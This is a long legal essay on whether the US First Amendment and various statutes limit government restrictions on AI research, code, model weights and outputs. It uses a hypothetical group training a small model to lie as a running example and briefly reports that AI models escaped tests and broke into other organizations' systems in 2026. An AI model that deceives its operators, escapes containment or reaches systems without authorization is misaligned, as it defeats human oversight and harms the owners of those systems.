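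The legal obstacles depend on whether the government classifies research or licenses a product. Mark and Scher call classification a "classic" prior restraint because it forbids private people to publish. The government would have to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Mark and Scher think this would be difficult without hard evidence, and as of September 2025, they had seen no demonstration of AI causing destruction on the necessary scale. They think academic research would have strong protection, but company research might have less because courts sometimes protect commercial speech less.

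They also argue that a secrecy label restrains nobody until the government enforces it. The New York Times printed the Pentagon Papers even though they were classified. But a national newspaper with its own lawyers can take that risk more easily than a graduate student can. If Congress made violating the label punishable by prison, most researchers would probably obey it without a court order.

Licensing the release of a model is in their scheme an "administrative" prior restraint, because the developer can still release it after getting permission. Courts accept some licensing systems that affect speech if they include procedural safeguards. The main precedent is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a system that required cinemas to submit films to a state censorship board before showing them. From this and related cases Mark and Scher draw four requirements:

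- clear standards for granting or refusing permission
- a prompt decision
- review by a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

A licensing law may not need these safeguards if it regulates only the time, place or manner of speech, not its content. For example, a city can require a permit for a large event in a park, regardless of the event's message.

Brennan's opinion in the Pentagon Papers case suggests that the government could not license papers the way *Freedman* allows it to license films. He called *Freedman* irrelevant because it concerned films that might be obscene, and the First Amendment does not protect obscenity. Later courts have applied *Freedman*'s safeguards more widely, for instance to business licenses. But an agency that read each AI paper and decided whether the public could see it would be doing what Minnesota's judge did to the Saturday Press. Quick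 decisions and a right of appeal would make this review less oppressive, but they would not make it constitutional.

A rule against papers on a particular subject would also face strict scrutiny, the harder of the two tests courts apply to laws that burden speech. The government must have a compelling interest, and the rule must restrict little speech beyond what that interest requires. Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to rules that don't depend on the content of the speech, an important interest is enough and the rule need not be as narrow. Mark and Scher expect some safety rules for models to qualify for intermediate scrutiny. A ban on publishing a scientific method could hardly qualify, since the agency would have to read the paper to know whether the ban applied.

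### What *Holder* adds

Regulators have a better precedent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Federal law forbids giving "material support" to a foreign group the government has designated as terrorist. The Humanitarian Law Project wanted to teach two such groups, the Kurdistan Workers' Party and the Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka, how to use the law and settle conflicts peacefully. The Court upheld the ban, even though it accepted that the ban restricted speech.

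The government only had to show that the help could free resources for violence or make the group look more legitimate. It did not have to prove that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher conclude that a future, uncertain harm can justify restricting speech. They expect the argument to work better for AI that helps someone make a biological weapon than for AI that escapes human control, which some judges may find too abstract.

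The statute's definitions also help regulators. The Justice Department noted in its brief that "training" means teaching a specific skill, and "expert advice" includes advice based on scientific or technical knowledge. An AI researcher who taught a designated group to build models would already face serious legal risk.

Researchers can reply that *Holder* was about help given to a particular recipient. The U.S. Supreme Court summarized the law as requiring the helper to know that the group was designated or had committed terrorism. The ruling also left people free to speak independently in a group's favor. A researcher who posts a paper publicly is not working with a terrorist group, even if its members can read it. The case involved a criminal statute, so the Court had no reason to apply the test for prior restraints.

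The researchers have the better argument on ordinary publication. But *Holder* shows how Congress might avoid the hardest test, by punishing publication afterwards instead of blocking it in advance. White raised that possibility in 1971. A law that made it a crime to publish a narrowly defined class of AI methods would face strict scrutiny, and the government could cite *Holder* to show that it need not wait for a disaster before acting. Such a law is probably a greater risk to researchers than an injunction, since few people would publish a paper if they could go to prison for it.

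### An order against a better training method

Suppose a university group finds a way to train a model to a given level of ability with a tenth of the usual computing power. The group plans to present the method at a conference. A federal agency hears about the talk and orders the university not to present the method or publish the paper.

Today the order would have no legal force, because Congress has given no agency power to classify AI research. If the agency asked a judge for an injunction, it would be in the same position as the government in 1971, with no statute behind it. Suppose instead that Congress had passed an AI version of the Atomic Energy Act. The agency would then have its authority, but it would still need evidence for the judge:

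- that the method works on large models, since many ideas that succeed on small ones do not
- that a tenfold saving would put a specific, catastrophic ability within reach of people who could not get it before
- that they could use it soon, without years of further work
- that nobody else has the method or is about to find it
- that the order covers only the technical passages that create the danger

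The fourth item may be the hardest to prove. AI laboratories work on similar problems at the same time, and the agency could not easily know what a competitor abroad had already found. If another group was likely to publish in three months, the injunction would delay disclosure by three months at most. That would not automatically defeat the government's case, because Warren thought a delay could matter a great deal with a weapon of mass destruction.

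| Approach | What the government must show | Likely result for the training method |
|---|---|---|
| Brennan in the Pentagon Papers case | Publication will inevitably and immediately cause a disaster | The university wins |
| Stewart and White in the same case | Publication will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage | The university very probably wins |
| Warren in the *Progressive* case | Publication could speed up a catastrophic capability | The government could win with strong expert evidence |
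| Strict scrutiny of a criminal ban, with *Holder* as precedent | A compelling interest and a narrow law | Uncertain, since the method has many harmless uses |
| Invention Secrecy Act | An agency head's opinion that disclosure would harm national security | The order takes effect, but only if the university seeks a patent |

The agency would most likely lose because the harm would not follow directly from publication. A reader of the paper would still have to gather data and computers, train a model, and then use it to do terrible harm. Warren ruled against the magazine even though readers of Morland's article also had a great deal left to do, but everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb would do. People would mostly use a cheaper training method to build chatbots and translation programs, and the agency would have to explain why it should suppress all of those uses to prevent the rare dangerous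 one.

The government would have a much stronger case if its testers had shown that a model trained with a certain amount of computing could guide an amateur through making a deadly virus, and that the new method made it possible to train such a model on an ordinary laptop. Nobody can recall a published paper, so the harm would be irreparable. Judges might disagree about whether it was also "direct", because a person would still have to choose to make the virus.

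In summer 2026, AI models escaped from tests and broke into other organizations' computers. A government lawyer can now cite these incidents, rather than hypothetical examples, to show that AI systems can do damage without anyone ordering it. That makes it easier to argue that the government's interest is compelling, and Mark and Scher's remark about the lack of a demonstration is now out of date. But the incidents began with companies' own models and faulty isolation during testing, not with a published paper, so they do little to prove that publishing a training method would cause direct and immediate harm. Unauthorized access to several companies' systems is also far less serious than the harm a hydrogen bomb could do.

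They would matter more for a paper that explained, step by step, how a model had escaped a type of test environment that other laboratories still used. The government could then name the systems at risk and ask for a delay until their operators had repaired them. Brennan would have rejected even a temporary order without proof of disaster. Another judge might accept a fixed two-week delay, although most safety researchers would probably agree to wait without an order.

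## Are source code, model weights and experiments protected like papers?

US courts protect a paper about AI far more strongly than the experiment it reports. Source code falls in between, because people read it and computers run it. Model weights probably get less protection than source code, since nobody can learn much by reading them. The three university researchers who trained a small model to lie would therefore have a strong constitutional claim to publish their paper, a fair claim to post their code, a doubtful one to post the weights, and a weak one to do the training.

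### The encryption cases

Lawyers who argue that code is speech usually begin with the case of Daniel Bernstein. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he devised an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in a mathematical paper and in source code. Later he translated the code almost word for word into English instructions. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a license to export the paper, the code or the instructions.

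Bernstein sued, and in May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him by two votes to one. Judge Fletcher's opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) treats the licensing rules as a prior restraint that gave officials boundless discretion and had too few procedural safeguards. She limited her ruling to source code as used by cryptographers, who write it partly to state ideas precisely and let colleagues check them. The dissenting judge thought encryption source code was a tool whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages.

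Fletcher expressed no opinion on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer produces from source code and then runs. Mark and Scher report that the court refused to treat object code as speech, but the court left the question open because it had no evidence about how people used object code for expression.

On September 30, 1999, less than five months after Fletcher issued her opinion, the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and Chief Judge Hug's order in *Daniel Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) withdrew the opinion. The larger panel never decided the case because the dispute became moot. Judges may still find Fletcher's reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

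The next case, brought by the Ohio law professor Peter Junger, has more legal force. Junger wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. Officials told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code without a license, but might need one for the same chapter in electronic form. The trial judge sided with the government, finding source code too functional for First Amendment protection.

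The Sixth Circuit reversed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Chief Judge Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. He thought a court should wait to consider what code does until it decides whether the government has justified the restriction. The government would then have to show that the harms were real and that its rule would reduce them. Because the government had just amended the encryption rules, Martin sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether they met that standard.

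### Code that breaks locks

The government did better when it could point to something harmful the code did. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the defendant had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, and federal copyright law forbids distributing tools for breaking such locks. The Second Circuit reasoned that the First Amendment applies when one programmer sends code to another, but not when a programmer gives commands to a computer. The court extended this protection even to object code, because a skilled reader can get information from it.

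Corley still lost. The law applied to the program because running it could unlock a DVD, regardless of what the code might also teach a reader. The court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the ban.

Matthew Green, a Johns Hopkins computer scientist who looks for security flaws, and the inventor Andrew Huang challenged the same copyright law. Huang wanted to sell a device for saving and editing protected video streams, and to publish its code. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Computer Code Can Be Regulated Because of What It Does* reprints much of the D.C. Circuit's 2022 decision against him. The government had conceded that code written for people to read is expressive, so the judges began by asking whether the law was content-based.

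Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to a content-based rule, which restricts speech because of its subject or message, but only intermediate scrutiny to a content-neutral rule, such as a limit on how loud a concert is. The court considered the copyright law content-neutral even though an official would have to read Huang's code to apply it, because the official would read the code only to learn what it made a computer do. The court relied on a 2022 Supreme Court case about a city that restricted signs advertising things located elsewhere. An inspector had to read each sign to apply that rule, but what the sign said didn't otherwise matter.

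The copyright law easily passed intermediate scrutiny. Huang's device would have defeated nearly every system for protecting streamed video, and the court thought the government had a substantial interest in preventing that.

### Is code speech?

US courts have accepted that source code can be speech when people use it to communicate, but a publisher can still lose. *Bernstein* is the only one of these four cases in which an appeals court struck down the restriction, and that opinion no longer has any force. The cases support something much narrower than the claim, often made without qualification, that US law protects code as speech. Open Future's *Code is speech, and speech is free*, for example, states that claim as a general rule and uses it to argue against limits on distributing AI models.

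In February 2026 another appeals court made the general claim even harder to defend. Defense Distributed publishes files for 3D-printing guns, including an untraceable plastic pistol. New Jersey made it a crime to give digital instructions for printing guns to residents who were not registered or licensed manufacturers. The company argued that all its code was speech.

The Third Circuit rejected that argument. Judge Krause, in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. To decide whether other code qualifies, a judge must consider these facts:

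- what kind of code it is, such as source code or object code
- how people use it
- who is communicating through it, and with whom
- what it is for
- what it communicates, if anything

The company had supplied almost none of these facts. Its complaint listed file formats without explaining what each file did or conveyed, and the company declined the trial judge's invitation to add more. The ruling therefore leaves open whether a publisher of gun files who supplied these facts could win.

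Krause thought Martin's comparison with a musical score was mistaken, because writing down a tune doesn't make anything happen, while code can set a machine working. Their disagreement affects who must prove what. In the Sixth Circuit, anyone who posts source code starts with First Amendment protection, and the government must justify the restriction. In the Third Circuit, the publisher must first show that the code communicates something. If the publisher fails, the law usually needs only a reasonable connection to a legitimate aim. Almost any safety law would pass this rational basis test.

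Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) treats the ruling as a gain for technology companies, because the court accepted that some code qualifies as protected speech. That is true in the Third Circuit, which had never ruled on the question, but the same approach would reduce protection in Ohio, where *Junger* already protects source code more strongly.

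Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to take the case. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, its lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), argue that the appeals courts now contradict each other and note that a federal judge in Florida adopted Krause's test within two weeks. New Jersey waived its right to reply, but the Court asked for a reply and the state filed one on November 25, according to the docket for the Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). By early December the Court had not announced whether it would hear the case.

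### Model weights

None of these cases involved model weights, so lawyers have to argue by analogy. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training and running a model but not the weights. Engineers write the algorithms in ordinary programming languages, discuss them with each other and learn them in graduate courses, but nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one.

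The law professor Alan Rozenshtein also concludes that weights serve mainly to instruct a machine. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) prints the source code for a toy model beside its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert would get nothing from looking at the numbers.

Rozenshtein also considers the objection that weights are scientific data. On this view, people learn little from the raw output of a seismograph either, but a law against publishing earthquake records would surely raise a free speech problem. He answers that people use weights mainly to run models, and only rarely as a description of the world. Krause's opinion would support him. She cites cases in which courts treated an aeronautical chart as a product, like a compass, because pilots simply rely on it, but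 treated a book about mushrooms as expression.

This argument is convincing for a company's chatbot, since nearly everyone who downloads the weights wants to use the chatbot. It is less convincing for the university group's small model, which other researchers would download to find out how the lying works. They would examine the numbers with software and change some of them to see what happens. Rozenshtein himself says that experts can learn about a model through sophisticated computational analysis, which would include this work. Under *Corley*, the group could argue that its posting is a communication between programmers, which counts as speech even if no one else can read the code.

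His best reply is an example borrowed from Orin Kerr, another law professor. The easiest way to explain a new padlock is to hand it over and let the other person take it apart. If that made the padlock speech, every object would be speech, because people can learn about any object by examining it. But the university group would post its weights alongside a paper so that readers could check the paper's claims. The weights would therefore be more like a technical appendix than a padlock, and the group would have the kind of evidence that Defense Distributed never offered.

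Several organizations defend open-weight release more broadly. The comment Rozenshtein was answering, led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, warned the Commerce Department that export controls on weights could hinder scientific dialogue. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), filed in the same proceeding, argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict both the publication and the use of open models. An article in Lawfare, an online magazine about law and national security, goes further, arguing that language models themselves have a clear claim to count as pure speech, which would subject restrictions on them to strict scrutiny.

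In 2024, critics used the comparison with source code to argue against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls their argument quite weak, although its authors disagreed about whether the bill was a good idea.

### What models produce

People can also argue that weights should be protected because the model needs them to produce its writing. The government can't ban the sale of a video game just because nobody can read its object code, since the ban would stop people from playing the game. Rozenshtein accepts that a restriction on weights could violate users' rights in the same way if it kept them from using a model, but he doubts that it usually would, because most people use models on a company's servers and never need the weights. Researchers are an exception, since they normally can't look inside a hosted model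 or retrain it however they like.

The argument depends on whether people have a constitutional right to receive a model's output. Corbin Barthold of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, says they do, because output is information and Americans have a right to encounter ideas and judge them. There is good precedent for protecting listeners, since the Supreme Court has protected Americans' access to foreign propaganda even though the propagandists had no First Amendment rights.

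Barthold also says that most current proposals to regulate AI output are content-based and would fail strict scrutiny. His examples are bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from AI, which restrict what a model may say to people. We can infer little from them about a limit on how much computing power a developer may use for training.

The law professor Peter Salib takes the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that when a chatbot answers a question, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. In his view, the model has no rights, its answer doesn't express its developers' views because they built it to say almost anything, and the answer is no more the user's speech than a human expert's answer would be. Mark and Scher, who cite Salib, agree that the model has no rights but expect courts to protect text that a person deliberately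 uses a model to produce.

A federal trial judge in Florida considered whether a chatbot's output is speech in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her teenage son died by suicide, and the company relied partly on the First Amendment in its defense. In May 2025 Judge Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", as quoted in *Is AI Chatbot Output Protected Speech Under the First Amendment?*. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Barrett, who asked whether a platform's owners make an expressive choice when they tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it decide which ones qualify.

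Conway's ruling gives Salib only limited support. She was deciding whether to dismiss the lawsuit at an early stage, and she declined to hold that output is speech without ruling that it isn't. Even if Salib is right, researchers could still quote a model's deceptive output in a paper, because the paper would be their own speech, with the transcripts as evidence.

### Training, running and testing a model

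In the copyright case, the law treated Green's book differently from the testing behind it. He wanted to break digital locks to look for security flaws, and to publish a book about the methods. He said that fear of liability had stopped him from investigating certain devices. The courts found that the ban on distributing lock-breaking tools didn't cover his book, because he had written it to teach. The ban on breaking locks did cover some of his testing. He dropped his personal challenge to that ban after the Librarian of Congress granted an exception for his research in 2018. The Librarian reconsiders these exceptions every three years.

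Green and Huang then asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down the whole law. Lawyers from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argued that the law impeded scientific research. The judges unanimously rejected the challenge in *Green v. United States Department of Justice* (2024). Judge Pillard classified breaking a digital lock as conduct, much like trespassing, because the act doesn't convey a message. She also quoted the Supreme Court's rule that the right to publish doesn't include an "unrestrained right to gather information".

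Courts have practical reasons to distinguish an experiment from a paper about it. An experiment can hurt people even if nobody ever writes about it, as the AI models that escaped from tests in summer 2026 showed. A right to do anything that might lead to a paper would also have no obvious limit, and could protect even a criminologist who robbed a bank for research.

*Green* is still only an analogy. Training a model on your own computers invades nobody's property, so a judge could decide that the comparison with trespass doesn't fit. Researchers would have several arguments for a right to investigate:

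- **Experiments are a step in making speech.** Courts have sometimes protected filming because a film can't exist without it. Pillard was willing to assume that some lock-breaking might qualify on the same ground, but the government would still need to pass only intermediate scrutiny. She rejected the broader argument because people also break locks to repair alarm clocks and medical devices.
- **Creating information is speech.** The Supreme Court wrote in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". Krause dismissed this as a remark that didn't decide the case.
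- **The First Amendment protects academic freedom.** This is why Mark and Scher expect strong protection for university research. But the leading cases concerned teachers' political views and associations, and it would be a considerable step from there to a right to train a dangerous model.
- **Running a model resembles reading.** A researcher who types questions and studies the answers is receiving information, which gives testing a better claim than training.

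A fifth argument depends on why the legislature acted. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government's interest must be unrelated to suppressing expression. A limit on large training runs would satisfy that condition if its purpose was to stop dangerous models from existing. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, want to ban some research because a better algorithm might spread. If a legislature adopted that reason, challengers could argue that it had banned experiments to keep people from learning and sharing the results.

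The university group might have a better chance of defeating a law that singled out its field than a general limit on computing power. The general limit would be fairly likely to survive a court challenge, because most people who train large models are making products. A ban aimed specifically at experiments on deceptive models would be easier to challenge, because those experiments usually result in a paper.

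I would not expect any of these arguments to stop a well-drafted ban.

The AI policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thinks people need to look for cases whose facts best show that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression, which suggests that the law is not yet clear. Due process arguments may not help much, since Mark and Scher consider them negligible as objections to a licensing system.

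A statute would therefore have to fill this gap. A clause that protected only publication would mostly repeat what the First Amendment already guarantees. Green could test devices because an official had written an exception for security research. AI researchers would need a similar exception for training, running and testing models, preferably one that doesn't expire every three years.

### Which test would each ban have to pass?

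Under intermediate scrutiny, a rule also must not restrict substantially more speech than its purpose requires. The table shows how the tests apply to four bans that might affect the university group.

| Ban | What it targets | Likely test | The group's chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a deceptive model | What the model does | Rational basis, or intermediate scrutiny if training counts as a step in making speech | Poor, unless the law aims at the knowledge |
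| Posting working training code | What the code makes a computer do | Intermediate scrutiny, if the code communicates something | Fair |
| Open-weight release | What the model can do | Rational basis or intermediate scrutiny | Uncertain, but better for a small research model |
| Describing the training method | The ideas | Strict scrutiny | Very good |

The training ban would be harder to classify if it defined the forbidden model by its output. A law against training models to produce criticism of the government would plainly be content-based, but the deception trait in Sanders and Casar's bill is less clear. *Green* lets the government regulate code for its function, but a language model functions by producing words, so deception is part of both its function and the content of its output. A court would probably call the rule content-neutral if it covered only models that cause their operators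 to lose control by deceiving them, since that harm doesn't depend on the subject of the deception.

Whether the law could restrict open-weight release would depend a lot on the model. If testers had shown that a model could guide an amateur through making a virus, the government could easily prove an important interest. It would also have a good argument that the law was narrow enough if it let approved laboratories share the weights. But the government would struggle to show what harm the university group's small model could do, so the group might win an exception even if the court upheld the law for everyone else.

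A ban on describing the method would face strict scrutiny because it restricts ideas. Under the Supreme Court's decision about signs, a rule isn't content-based merely because an official must read the paper to apply it. But an official reading Huang's code wanted to know what it would make a computer do, and a paper doesn't make a computer do anything.

AI is making the distinction between source code and a written description less useful. Bernstein's English instructions contained essentially the same information as his source code, but a person had to turn them into a program. Current AI models can turn a clear description of a method into working code. A government that banned only the code would therefore find it harder to prove that the ban reduced any danger. If it banned the description too, that ban would have to pass strict scrutiny.

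## How have earlier US statutes stopped agencies from banning publication?

Congress has protected publication most effectively by denying the President the power to ban it. It did this in a 1988 clause covering trade in books, films and similar material. Treasury officials later read the clause so narrowly that an American editor who corrected an Iranian scientist's grammar without a license could in theory go to prison, but in 2020 two federal judges used it to block a ban on TikTok. Export controls also protect published research, but mostly through executive branch rules, which officials can change without a vote in Congress.

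### A limit on the President's power

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and then block almost any dealing in property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) uses this Act and an older wartime law to run trade embargoes. The 1977 Act protected personal messages from the start, but not trade in books.

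Judges had accepted embargoes that kept out foreign publications, because the government's purpose was to deny money to a hostile country and the loss to readers was incidental. Officials seized shipments of magazines and books. Treasury allowed Americans to import Cuban publications, but it made them pay into a blocked US bank account that the Cuban seller couldn't use, so few sellers had reason to accept an order.

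Representative Howard Berman, a California Democrat, wrote the clause that ended this. Under the Berman Amendment, now part of the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* section, the President's emergency power "does not include the authority to regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly," the import or export of informational materials, such as publications, films and photographs. The word "indirectly" addressed the blocked accounts, since a payment rule could now be unlawful for its effect on books.

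The clause has exceptions for some export-controlled materials and for acts that the espionage laws forbid. A spy can't defend himself by calling stolen defense secrets "informational materials."

### How Treasury narrowed the clause

According to the Association of University Presses' *OFAC Lawsuit Background*, OFAC conceded in new regulations in 1989 that Americans could trade in informational materials, but only if these were "fully created and in existence" at the date of the deal. An American publisher could therefore import a finished Cuban novel but needed permission to commission one. OFAC also kept control over marketing and substantive changes to a foreign author's work.

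OFAC also excluded intangible items. ABC had agreed to pay $8.7 million to broadcast the 1991 Pan American Games from Havana, most of it to the Cuban organizers. OFAC refused to license such a large payment, and in 1990 a New York judge upheld its interpretation of the amendment. In 1989, a Florida judge had interpreted the same wording more broadly in a case about original artwork.

Congress responded in 1994 with the Free Trade in Ideas Act. The act extended the clause to "information" as well as informational materials, "regardless of format or medium of transmission", and added artworks and CD-ROMs to the examples. The committee that settled the final text wrote that no embargo may restrict information the First Amendment protects.

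Congress did not mention unfinished works in the statute, however, and OFAC kept that part of its rule. The Association of University Presses thinks keeping it defied Congress, because the committee's report also mentioned electronic transmissions, which people normally have to contract for before the information exists. The Third Circuit drew the opposite conclusion in *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), reasoning that Congress probably knew about OFAC's rule in 1994 and could have overturned it, but corrected other parts instead.

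That case concerned a businessman who sold chemical-industry software to Iranian buyers and offered to adapt it for them. The court let OFAC distinguish between material that a seller distributes to everyone in the same form and material made to order for one customer. That distinction would favor an open-weight model over a model that a developer adapts for one foreign client, if a court accepted weights as informational materials. The court also deferred to OFAC's interpretation, which courts may no longer do after *Loper Bright*. The Supreme Court left older rulings that relied on such deference in place, but a judge outside the Third Circuit could decide the question anew.

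### The license to correct grammar

Scholarly publishers apparently didn't realize how much power OFAC still claimed until September 2003, when it told the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) that editing manuscripts from Iran required a license. IEEE, which publishes many of the main journals in computing, had been dealing with the embargo since 2001, when a bank flagged one of its transactions. The American Historical Association quotes OFAC's letter, in which OFAC counted reordering sentences, correcting grammar and replacing inappropriate words as services that might produce "a substantively altered or enhanced product". IEEE could publish an Iranian paper without a license only if the author supplied it ready to print.

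In another ruling that month, OFAC decided that an American could not publish an Iranian author's book, because publishing a book inherently involves marketing, design and other services. On this reading, the Berman Amendment protected importing a text but not the work needed to publish it. Violators faced up to ten years in prison and fines of up to $1 million, and many publishers dropped projects.

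In *Letter from Rep. Berman to Richard Newcomb, Director of OFAC*, Berman (2004) objected directly to Newcomb, who had written the IEEE letter. He called the ruling "patently absurd" and argued that editing is part of peer review, which scientists use to check each other's work. A clause protecting AI research could have the same problem. If it covered "publication" but not sharing a draft, replicating a result or helping a co-author fix an experiment, an agency could still forbid the collaboration behind a paper.

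On April 2, 2004, OFAC reversed its position on IEEE and ruled that the organization's whole process of review, editing and publication was exempt (IEEE Spectrum, *U.S. Treasury Department Issues Free Press Ruling*, 2004). But it based the ruling on IEEE's procedures. PEN America's *First Amendment problems remain in wake of latest OFAC pronouncement* points out that other publishers, who worked with their authors in different ways, still couldn't tell whether they needed a license.

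Two publishers' associations, the writers' group PEN American Center and the small independent house Arcade Publishing sued in September 2004. Shirin Ebadi, the Iranian human rights lawyer and Nobel laureate, joined the suit in October because she feared that the rules would keep her memoir from American readers. The rules also threatened an article by Iranian scientists on identifying earthquake hazards and had held up corrections to a field guide to Cuban birds.

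OFAC reversed almost all of the disputed prohibitions on December 15, about three months after the suit began, according to The Scientist's *OFAC reverses embargo ruling*. It issued general licenses, which are standing permissions that require no application. OFAC described these as covering publishing activities "not already exempt from regulation", which preserved its claim that it could regulate some publishing. Berman complained that "OFAC is still acting like they have the authority to grant permission", as quoted in Physics Today's *Publishing restrictions eased but not rescinded*. The new licenses also excluded many government bodies, which left the position of scientists at state research institutes uncertain.

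The parties then negotiated for nearly three more years, mainly over electronic publishing. OFAC revised the licenses in August 2007 (OFAC, 2007), and the plaintiffs dropped the case while reserving the right to sue again. According to the Association of University Presses' *Government Issues New Regulations on Publications from Cuba, Iran, and Sudan*, 55 mostly nonprofit publishers helped pay for the case. The plaintiffs got nearly everything they wanted in practice, but no judge ruled on whether OFAC could license publishing at all.

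### The TikTok orders

The clause got a much quicker test in 2020. On August 6, President Trump used his emergency powers against TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. He cited the danger that China could obtain Americans' data and spread propaganda through the app. On September 18, the Commerce Department published a list of forbidden transactions. App stores would have to stop distributing TikTok on September 27, and American companies would be barred from providing the hosting and network services it needed from November 12.

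TikTok sued the day the list came out. Nine days later, Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the app-store ban, a few hours before it would have taken effect. In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), he rejected the government's main defense, that it had restricted only deals between businesses, not what users posted. He reasoned that the Berman Amendment covers commercial materials and indirect regulation, and that people can't exchange videos on an app that has no servers.

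The government also relied on the espionage exception. Nichols thought it implausible that people's dance videos, photos or even personal details amounted to defense secrets. He had more sympathy for the government's complaint that his reading would stop the President from dealing with hostile control of data services, but he found nothing in the statute to support an exception for such cases.

Three people who earned money from TikTok videos brought a separate case in Pennsylvania. In September, Judge Wendy Beetlestone denied their request for an emergency order. They had not persuaded her that their constitutional claims, including those under the First Amendment, would succeed, and had not yet shown that the violation of the statute would cause them irreparable harm. A month later she blocked all the November restrictions under the Berman Amendment, a clause Congress had written for magazines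 and posters, without deciding the constitutional questions.

The two judges interpreted "indirectly" differently. In *Marland v. Trump* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, 2020), Beetlestone looked at the ban's effect. She reasoned that more than 100 million Americans would lose a place to exchange information, so it didn't matter whether officials had meant to regulate information or business deals. She accepted that some effects would be too remote to count but thought this one clearly wasn't.

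In the second *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* opinion from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (December 2020), Judge Nichols explained that a rule regulates information indirectly when controlling information is one of its goals. Otherwise the burden on information is only incidental, and the statute allows it. For example, the government might be able to close the New York Times for smuggling drugs with its newspapers, but it couldn't try to suppress the news by barring companies from selling the Times ink. Nichols identified the government's goals from Trump's order and a Commerce memorandum, both of which discussed propaganda at length.

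Under a purpose test, officials can improve their chances in court by keeping any worry about speech out of their documents. An effect test is harder to avoid this way, but the judge has to decide how large an effect is enough.

A law barring an AI agency from restricting publication "directly or indirectly" would, under both Nichols's and Beetlestone's tests, stop the agency from forbidding cloud companies to rent computers to any laboratory that published its training methods. If the agency instead limited how much computing anyone could rent, and a laboratory had to abandon an experimental training run it had planned to write up, neither judge's reading would reliably protect the run. Nichols would probably call the lost paper an incidental burden, and Beetlestone might well call it too remote.

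In his December ruling, Nichols also declined to follow OFAC's rule about unfinished works, which the government had cited in defense of the ban. He found that the rule went too far because it allowed officials to regulate services such as marketing even when their real aim was to control information. No judge had criticized the rule so directly in the 31 years since OFAC issued it in 1989.

The government appealed, but President Biden revoked the orders on June 9, 2021. Thompson Hine's *TikTok and WeChat National Security Cases Are Dismissed* (2021) reports that the parties then ended the lawsuits as moot. The appeals courts dismissed the appeals that July at the government's request, according to Reuters' *U.S. appeals courts dismiss government's appeals of TikTok rulings* (2021). The TikTok rulings therefore remain trial judges' preliminary decisions, which other judges can follow or ignore.

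### How Congress got past its own clause

In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. The Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) explains that the act effectively required TikTok to separate from its Chinese owner to keep operating in the United States. The Berman Amendment did not apply because it limits only the President's emergency powers, and the act did not rely on them.

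TikTok had only constitutional arguments left, and the Supreme Court upheld the law 9–0 on January 17, 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland*). The Court applied intermediate scrutiny and found an important government interest unrelated to suppressing expression (National Constitution Center, *Supreme Court allows TikTok ban to go into effect*).

The Berman Amendment succeeded in holding off a TikTok ban that the President tried to impose in seven weeks, and almost four years passed before both houses of Congress voted for a different law. That law let TikTok stay if it changed owners, whereas Commerce's 2020 restrictions would have taken effect even if ByteDance had sold the app. Nichols gave this as one of his reasons for blocking them.

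### Published research under export control

US export rules can affect researchers who never ship anything. Showing controlled technology to a foreign student in an American laboratory can count as an export, and so can posting a file that people abroad can download. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules for most civilian technology.

Its regulations exclude published information and software. Something counts as published when the public can get it and pass it on without restriction, for example from a library, an open conference or a public website. The exclusion also covers manuscripts that authors submit to journals for publication, so a dispute like the one over IEEE's editing would be less likely under these regulations.

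The regulations separately exclude anything that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research is basic or applied work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily shared broadly, and which the researchers have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or national security reasons. The method and results of the three university researchers who trained a small model to lie should qualify, even though they had a practical use in mind.

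The exclusion covers the group's model weights if it posts them. If the group keeps them private because it decides the model is too dangerous to release, it no longer intends to publish them, and the exclusion stops applying. A small research model would rarely need a license anyway, but a group that withheld a more powerful model out of caution could have to follow rules that a reckless group avoided by posting everything.

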